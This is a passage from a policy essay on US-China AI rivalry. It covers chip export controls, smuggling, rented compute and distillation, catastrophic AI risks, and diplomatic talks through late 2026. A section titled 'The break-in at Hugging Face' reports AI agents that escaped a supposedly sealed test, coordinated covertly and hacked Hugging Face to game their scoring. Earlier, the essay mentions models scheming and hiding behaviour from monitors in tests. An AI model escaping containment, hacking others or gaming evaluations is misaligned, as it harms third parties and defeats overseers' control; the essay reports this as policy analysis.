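| Power of each, in H100s | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
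| **Huawei total, in H100s** | 560,000 | 325,000 | 180,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 2 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Power of each, in H100s | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Other Nvidia chips | 5 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| **Nvidia total, in H100s** | 9 million | 13 million | 22 million |
| **Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's** | 16 times | 40 times | 122 times |

The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest implies a large gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026, adjusted for performance. Kahl thought the processors in Huawei's 2025 chips had probably been smuggled from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If so, Huawei may be in a weaker position than the table suggests.

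China's chip production is a fortieth of the United States', yet it has a fifth or a seventh as much compute. This is partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world and both countries still use chips from earlier years. But the main reason is probably that much of China's compute comes from American chips. Most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia hardware, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. If China does rely on American chips this much, its position in the next few years depends less on Huawei's factories than on how many American chips Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent.

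### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Biden administration's last attempt to control chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the whole world. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt, while China, Russia and Iran faced the strictest limits. About 150 countries fell in between, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, and many of them were furious. Kahl had likewise called for "a coherent and truly global strategy" in an early 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs.

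Trump rescinded the rule in May 2025, around the time it was due to take effect. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis that month had recommended keeping some form of tiers, giving better terms to partners such as India and Poland, and doing more to stop smuggling. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported that by late July the administration was debating whether to replace the rule.

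In November Kahl said there was "a lot of goodness" in Trump's approach of letting American companies export freely to other countries, though it would leave out the poorest ones. He gave the administration a B+ for spreading American technology and cutting red tape. In July he and Mitre had also told Washington to "enforce strict export controls." Kahl seems to want loose rules for partners and tight ones for China. These aims conflict when a partner's data center has Chinese customers.

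Policy on direct sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the Biden limits. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April, then said three months later that it would approve licenses, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Sacks argued that the sales would take customers from Huawei, Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reported. In August the government agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said made export controls "something like a bargaining chip."

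In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which Kahl called Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. According to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the rule allowing these sales on January 13, and the next day Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff that works as an export fee on the chips. The H200 is six times more powerful than the other American chips China may buy, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that the United States was still not selling Blackwells to China, as the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026) reported.

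Kahl's objection to the H200 decision is unusual because he doesn't predict that it will let China win. He thinks American companies would still have more and better chips, so they would keep their lead in the most advanced AI services. But most uses of AI need only a good model and enough compute to run it for many customers, and China lacks the compute. With H200s, Chinese companies could offer cheap, slightly less advanced AI around the world and build it into factories and machines, where China is already strong. This would produce the asymmetric bipolarity he forecasts, with each country further ahead in its own part of the field.

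The argument assumes that the extra chips would mostly be used to run models, but Chinese labs could also use H200s to train better ones. If they bought enough, the gap in models would narrow too, and the contest would be closer everywhere instead of divided. That would strengthen Kahl's case against the sales but weaken his forecast.

### Self-reliance and lost revenue

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that controls push China to build its own chip industry and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American compute. The Asia Society paper makes a similar case, noting that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were already adapting models to Chinese chips. Trump's advisers hoped that Nvidia's sales would also deprive Chinese chipmakers of money they need for research.

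Kahl replies that Huawei can't catch up soon, however much it earns, because it doesn't have ASML's best machines or enough advanced memory. He told Chivvis that this "gives us time." His answer is good for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s, since a long ban gives Chinese engineers time and motive to find substitutes.

Another reply is that Beijing wants its own chips anyway. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepted that Biden's controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance, but said that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's goals. Experience with the H200 has partly confirmed this. Months after sales became legal, Lutnick testified that none had been completed, and a Washington Times opinion piece that favored the sales blamed both American and Chinese restrictions. In July FDD described Beijing as trying to ease the strain on its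 AI companies while still pushing self-sufficiency. China may therefore import enough American chips to keep its labs going and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, in which case the sales would create little dependence.

The lost revenue is a real cost, but Nvidia has borne it. Its market value reached about $5.7 trillion in October 2026, according to CFR's *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, even though it could not sell its best chips to China. After the H200 decision, Brookings published a more general defense of looser controls. It argued that AI progress had plateaued, so strict controls would cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market without protecting any approaching breakthrough. AI progress since then has weakened the claim of a plateau.

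### Smuggling, rented compute and distillation

On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast in the summer of 2026, Kahl acknowledged that Chinese labs had trained some models on smuggled Blackwell chips in illicit data centers, and that there were reports of them remotely using computers in places like Malaysia. He asked whether this meant that export controls were "a fool's errand" or "a game that you have to keep playing" by tightening them.

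He put the question to Chhabra of Anthropic, who answered by asking where China would be without any controls. Chhabra said China has excellent researchers and is adding seven to eight times as much energy as the United States, but the heads of its AI labs complain about a lack of compute. The makers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already struggling to serve all their users. He thought it "very possible" that China would be in the lead without the controls. Chhabra has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic competes with those labs and he coordinated the Biden administration's technology strategy toward China. His account of the shortage has better support than his guess about the lead, since the Carnegie Endowment also reported that Chinese developers consistently name chips as their main constraint, and that Alibaba and Tencent were pressing their government to let them import H200s.

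Smuggling is more an enforcement problem than an argument against controls. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, a federal prosecutor in Texas had already publicized the interception of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with the 7 million Nvidia was shipping that year, though nobody knows how many others got through.

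Renting is harder to stop because the chips never enter China. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that, unlike a missile, an AI chip doesn't have to be in your basement for you to use it. A Chinese company could legally train a model in a Malaysian data center on chips it was barred from importing.

Distillation is another way around chip controls. Kahl said on the podcast that a lab does this by sending many questions to a model such as Claude and using the answers to refine its own. Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it might be around 18 without distillation. On those figures, distillation has shortened the lead by 9 to 12 months, at least as much as remains. Baker of OpenAI, who put the lead at about six months, was more cautious about its effect. She said that developers also use distillation for legitimate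 purposes, and that China's researchers would have very capable models without it. Her main worry was that labs copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Both guests work for companies that lose business to such copies, and neither explained how to calculate distillation's effect on the lead.

Chip controls can't prevent distillation, but they limit what a lab can do with the result. As Chhabra puts it, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." A distilled model still takes a lot of compute to train, and more to run for millions of customers. Kahl also emphasizes the compute needed to serve models. The controls may therefore do more to slow the spread of Chinese AI than to keep Chinese models from improving.

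### The position in December 2026

The argument over leaks became a political scandal in November 2026. The Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into chips diverted to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting, describes an administration divided over how to regulate such sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites press reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Commerce also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted action. Huang resigned on November 12, according to FPRI's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). On November 23, Commerce blacklisted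 Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities.

In between, the government moved against rented compute. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. It took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has three main parts:

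- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters or an American parent. Exporters must report the exempt shipments.
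- Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The rule came months after Kahl's podcast remarks and addresses the Malaysian loophole he described. But it also hinders the spread of American AI to populous countries where he wants it adopted, such as Indonesia and Brazil, because their own companies now need permission to import the chips. The exemption for American firms limits the harm by letting American cloud companies build there.

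Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said on November 29 that the government would tighten export controls if chips had reached China, and would apply more rigorous procedures to sales of next-generation chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). CFR noted that questions remained about how the government would enforce the November rule.

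Rhodium, a research firm, estimated in early December what two different policies would do to the compute gap. It compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the strict scenario, Washington stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses, and the gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. The gap then peaks at 7 times in 2027 and shrinks. By 2030 the result also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production:

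| US-China compute gap in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections allow a rough test of Huang's objection. For any given rate of Chinese progress, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict controls are what make China's chip industry succeed, and a looser policy would have kept it weak, the American lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. Even on this assumption, the one most favorable to Huang, strict controls give the United States a wider lead for several years before the advantage disappears by 2030. They would still have reduced American companies' sales, and Washington would have given up whatever influence China's dependence might have brought. The value of a temporarily wider lead depends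 on whether AI soon begins to improve itself, which Rhodium treats as the central question in the dispute.

Rhodium thinks the United States will most likely not commit fully to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the influence of technology executives in the White House keeps changing. It expects Beijing to continue building its own chips in the meantime.

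## Catastrophic AI risks and talks with Beijing

Chip controls help the United States stay ahead of China, but Kahl also worries about dangers that threaten both countries, regardless of which one leads. In November 2025, he and Chivvis discussed the three that worry him most: a catastrophic cyberattack, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and AI that acts on its own goals.

### How the disasters could happen

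Kahl's biggest near-term fear is a cyberattack. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let people who can't program get working software by describing it. Someone with a laptop could ask for a program that brings down the local bank. Most attempts would fail, but Kahl thinks one might occasionally work. The tools would also save skilled hackers time and add to what they can do. An attack could shut down hospitals, the East Coast power grid or the stock market.

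In the bioterrorism case, AI helps terrorists release a pathogen that spreads more easily than COVID, takes longer to cause symptoms and kills more of the people it infects. Millions could die. Kahl acknowledged that terrorists have rarely wanted such weapons, but said "all it takes is one." He also acknowledged that they would have to produce the pathogen in a laboratory, but he thinks this obstacle is shrinking because many labs are becoming automated and accessible over the internet.

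The danger from AI itself is misalignment, in which a system does not pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Kahl described how a very powerful model could pursue its own objectives by acting through computer networks or manipulating people. He noted that the most advanced models had already shown signs of scheming in tests and of hiding bad behavior from the people monitoring them.

Many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration dismissed such scenarios as the work of "doomers" who exaggerate threats to slow innovation. Kahl answered that people could take the risks seriously without accepting the darkest predictions, because some risks were already emerging and people could judge them from data. He noted that the administration's own AI plan of July 2025 discussed some of these risks, under the heading of security instead of safety. He also feared that officials who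 understood the problem would hold back to avoid being called doomers. His answer was weakest on rogue AI, for which he could cite only behavior in tests.

In July 2025 Kahl and Mitre passed on a warning from experts at leading labs that their models would probably become able that year to help attackers design pathogens or launch devastating cyberattacks. Events soon supported the warning about hacking, though the clearest sign, Anthropic's Mythos, came in the spring of 2026, a few months later than predicted. The ability to help design pathogens seemed to be developing more slowly, since Kahl was still asking that summer about a possible "Mythos moment for bio."

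### The race to the bottom

Kahl and Mitre think competition makes these dangers worse. Testing a model and adding safeguards takes time, which a competitor can use to get ahead, so both sides are tempted to cut corners even if both would be safer if neither did. They warned that this could lead to misuse by terrorists or rogue states, accidental military escalation, or loss of control over a superintelligent system. They wanted the US government to rehearse such crises in simulations.

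Caution may reduce a country's lead less than this suggests. If American officials tested each new model for 30 days, a period Kahl later used as an example, a six-month lead over China would shrink to five months and stay there, as long as the companies kept working on the next model during the tests. A 30-day delay matters more between American companies, which often release competing models within weeks of each other, but none would fall behind the others if all had to wait equally. Much of the race to the bottom is therefore a domestic problem that Washington could reduce without Beijing's cooperation.

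### The break-in at Hugging Face

In November 2025 Kahl did not think the world had reached the point of rogue AI. He said AI systems were not integrated enough with the real world or effective enough as agents, but that rogue AI could become a serious concern within five years.

Eight months later, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in what it thought was a sealed environment. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

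On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that summer, Baker of OpenAI called this reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. She said the model knew that Hugging Face held the answer key. METR's explanation was slightly different. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

The break-in undercut both of Kahl's reasons for thinking the danger was still some way off. The agents were effective enough, and nobody had to connect them to Hugging Face because they could hack their way in. His forecast still held, but only because "within five years" includes the first year. Still, the incident was far from a catastrophe, and the agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set them, whereas Kahl had described AI pursuing its own objectives in the interview.

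His later account fits the incident better. On the podcast he said that a powerful agent could also cause harm while carrying out an assigned task, without being evil like the rogue superintelligences people used to imagine, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet. Chhabra of Anthropic added that the consequences could compound as agents take on more important work. This argument is easier to defend against the charge of doomerism because it does not require hostile machines and a real case now supports it.

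### Testing and regulating frontier models

Kahl agreed with Chivvis that an incident was what was most likely to slow AI development. He expected no large regulatory framework while Trump was president and Republicans controlled Congress, and he thought such a framework would be highly unlikely even if Democrats won one chamber.

The administration changed course without a new law. By the summer of 2026, Kahl said, it had acted to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had apparently asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. He cited the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that this was becoming a de facto licensing regime. The models' abilities seem to have changed officials' minds more than any disaster did. These steps delayed releases but did not stop companies from training the next model. The Hugging Face break-in did not lead to a national slowdown either. OpenAI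 called it a "warning shot," and California sued the company in November over allegedly inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

Kahl told his guests that, whatever one thinks of the policy, companies would benefit from knowing the government's testing standards and having a process they can plan around. Chhabra thought the outline of that process was already visible. Officials want to test models before release, check the safeguards on those open to the public, and have a say in who can use restricted ones. He also wanted an agreed response to alleged jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), because adversaries might exploit fears about them.

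Kahl also asked about Google's proposal for an outside auditor that industry would fund but not govern. Baker compared it to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and said OpenAI was interested. Chhabra thought the government would still need to run some tests itself. Kahl did not say whether he favored the idea.

Predictable rules will not help much without capable testers. Baker said the government needs far more people who can evaluate frontier models, and that models were already becoming too capable for existing benchmarks. Kahl complained in November 2025 that job cuts were depleting the government's capacity to make such decisions.

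### The argument for talks

One reason to talk to Beijing is that American testing cannot prevent the release of Chinese models. Anyone can download many of these models, and Chhabra noted that users with access to a model's parameters can break its safeguards more easily.

Kahl's main reason for talks with Beijing is that the two countries share some interests. China does not want terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he says its Communist Party is "obsessed with control," so it does not want AI out of control. He thinks both governments want humans in charge of AI, though they may disagree about which values it should serve. He and Mitre suggested starting narrowly, with information about AI incidents and good practices for safety and control.

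Kahl's precedents are two cases of US-Soviet cooperation during the Cold War, the eradication of smallpox and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Doctors could check the results of the smallpox campaign because an outbreak is hard to hide, but the Soviet Union still secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, while the superpowers kept theirs, so it is a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists than for restraining the United States and China. It also relied on inspectors who could track uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone can copy a downloadable AI model.

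China's policy on open models is a test of how much it shares Kahl's fears. On the podcast, Kahl asked whether Beijing would eventually limit their release, since people could use them to hack Chinese infrastructure or get around internet censorship. Chhabra found it hard to imagine the Party never becoming concerned. He speculated that Beijing had thought its firewall made it safer than the United States, but might come to worry about its own security.

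The United States and China have less common ground on hacking by governments. Kahl told Chivvis that China had planted malware in American infrastructure, probably to cut off electricity during a war. Talks about terrorists would not remove that threat.

By Kahl's account, Beijing also treated dialogue as a favor to Washington and attached conditions to it. It would discuss AI and strategic stability only if the United States lifted export controls, and AI and nuclear security only after Washington promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This was his impression from outside the meetings, and he suggested asking officials who had attended, including Sullivan and Chhabra.

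Talks can still be useful to Washington when Beijing bargains this way. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Kahl has taken part in some track-two talks (unofficial meetings between experts) and wants them to continue. But he thinks the governments also need to talk directly (track one) about AI, and perhaps about nuclear weapons, space and cyber conflict.

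### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Kahl credits the Biden administration's efforts with one meaningful result, a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl, who had left government more than a year earlier, recalled this as a G20 meeting. The two leaders met in Lima, Peru, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, two days before the G20 summit opened in Rio de Janeiro.

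The statement is a political commitment that does not legally bind Trump or Xi and includes no way to check compliance. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not conventional weapons or AI that warns of an attack, recommends targets or advises a leader. The United States had already made a broader pledge in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement.

Kahl said it took years to get China to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and his understanding is that Xi did so partly as a favor to Biden, who was leaving office. He was "not yet convinced that China takes this question seriously." That doubt fits poorly with his argument for talks, which assumes that Beijing has its own reasons to keep humans in control. Both could be true if Xi never planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, since he would then have given up little by agreeing and could still have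 won some goodwill.

### Whether either side would slow down

Chivvis wanted to go further than talks. He argued that most of what the United States could lose to China in AI is important but not catastrophic, unlike the dangers they had discussed. Since America was ahead, he thought it had some room to go slowly and look for common ground. Kahl agreed on looking for common ground but doubted that either country would slow down or force its companies to, because both see leadership in AI as closely tied to their prosperity, security and way of life.

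Chivvis replied that arms control is about this kind of restraint. Kahl accepted the comparison but said verification would be much harder, because inspectors can count bombers on a runway or missiles in a field, while AI will be "laced into everything."

That is a strong objection to limits on how countries use AI, but limits on training the largest models might be easier to check, because training requires big data centers and chips that few companies can make. Better algorithms would still let each side do more with the same chips, so the limits would need regular revision. Governments had shown little interest in trying. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement and described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

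Kahl also thinks falling behind could be catastrophic if it weakened deterrence and led to a war over Taiwan. But the drones he wants for Taiwan's defense mostly don't need frontier models, so the risk of war is a better reason to build those drones than to race toward AGI.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed pacing frontier development in 2026, which suggests that not every company in the race opposes slowing down. But a company that slowed down alone would lose ground, so the idea probably needs government support. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, saying it would help China catch up.

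### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

In November 2025 Kahl saw "zero appetite" in the Trump administration for talks with China on these risks. He hoped that a trade deal might open channels for other subjects, and something close to that happened. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed trade and agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks." Days later, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

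At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. China announced the same results, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

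The incident channel is close to the first step Kahl and Mitre had proposed, but its rules are vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). With such vague rules, Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved American companies. Mistrust makes each side less likely to share such information. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that accusations of AI theft were adding to the rivalry, though experts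 saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

Kahl had said Beijing used to demand an export concession, but it did not get one. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Xi still called for coordination on AI's security risks. He may have valued the tariff reductions and trade truce from the earlier meetings, or the AI agreement may have required little of him.

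It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come.

Bessent announced a new pledge after Shenzhen, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. That narrower promise would still allow drones to choose every target once a general had ordered an invasion.

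The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military pledge. The Lima statement covered less but was firmer, because both governments published it. Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

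Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Discussion of AI will compete for time with the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
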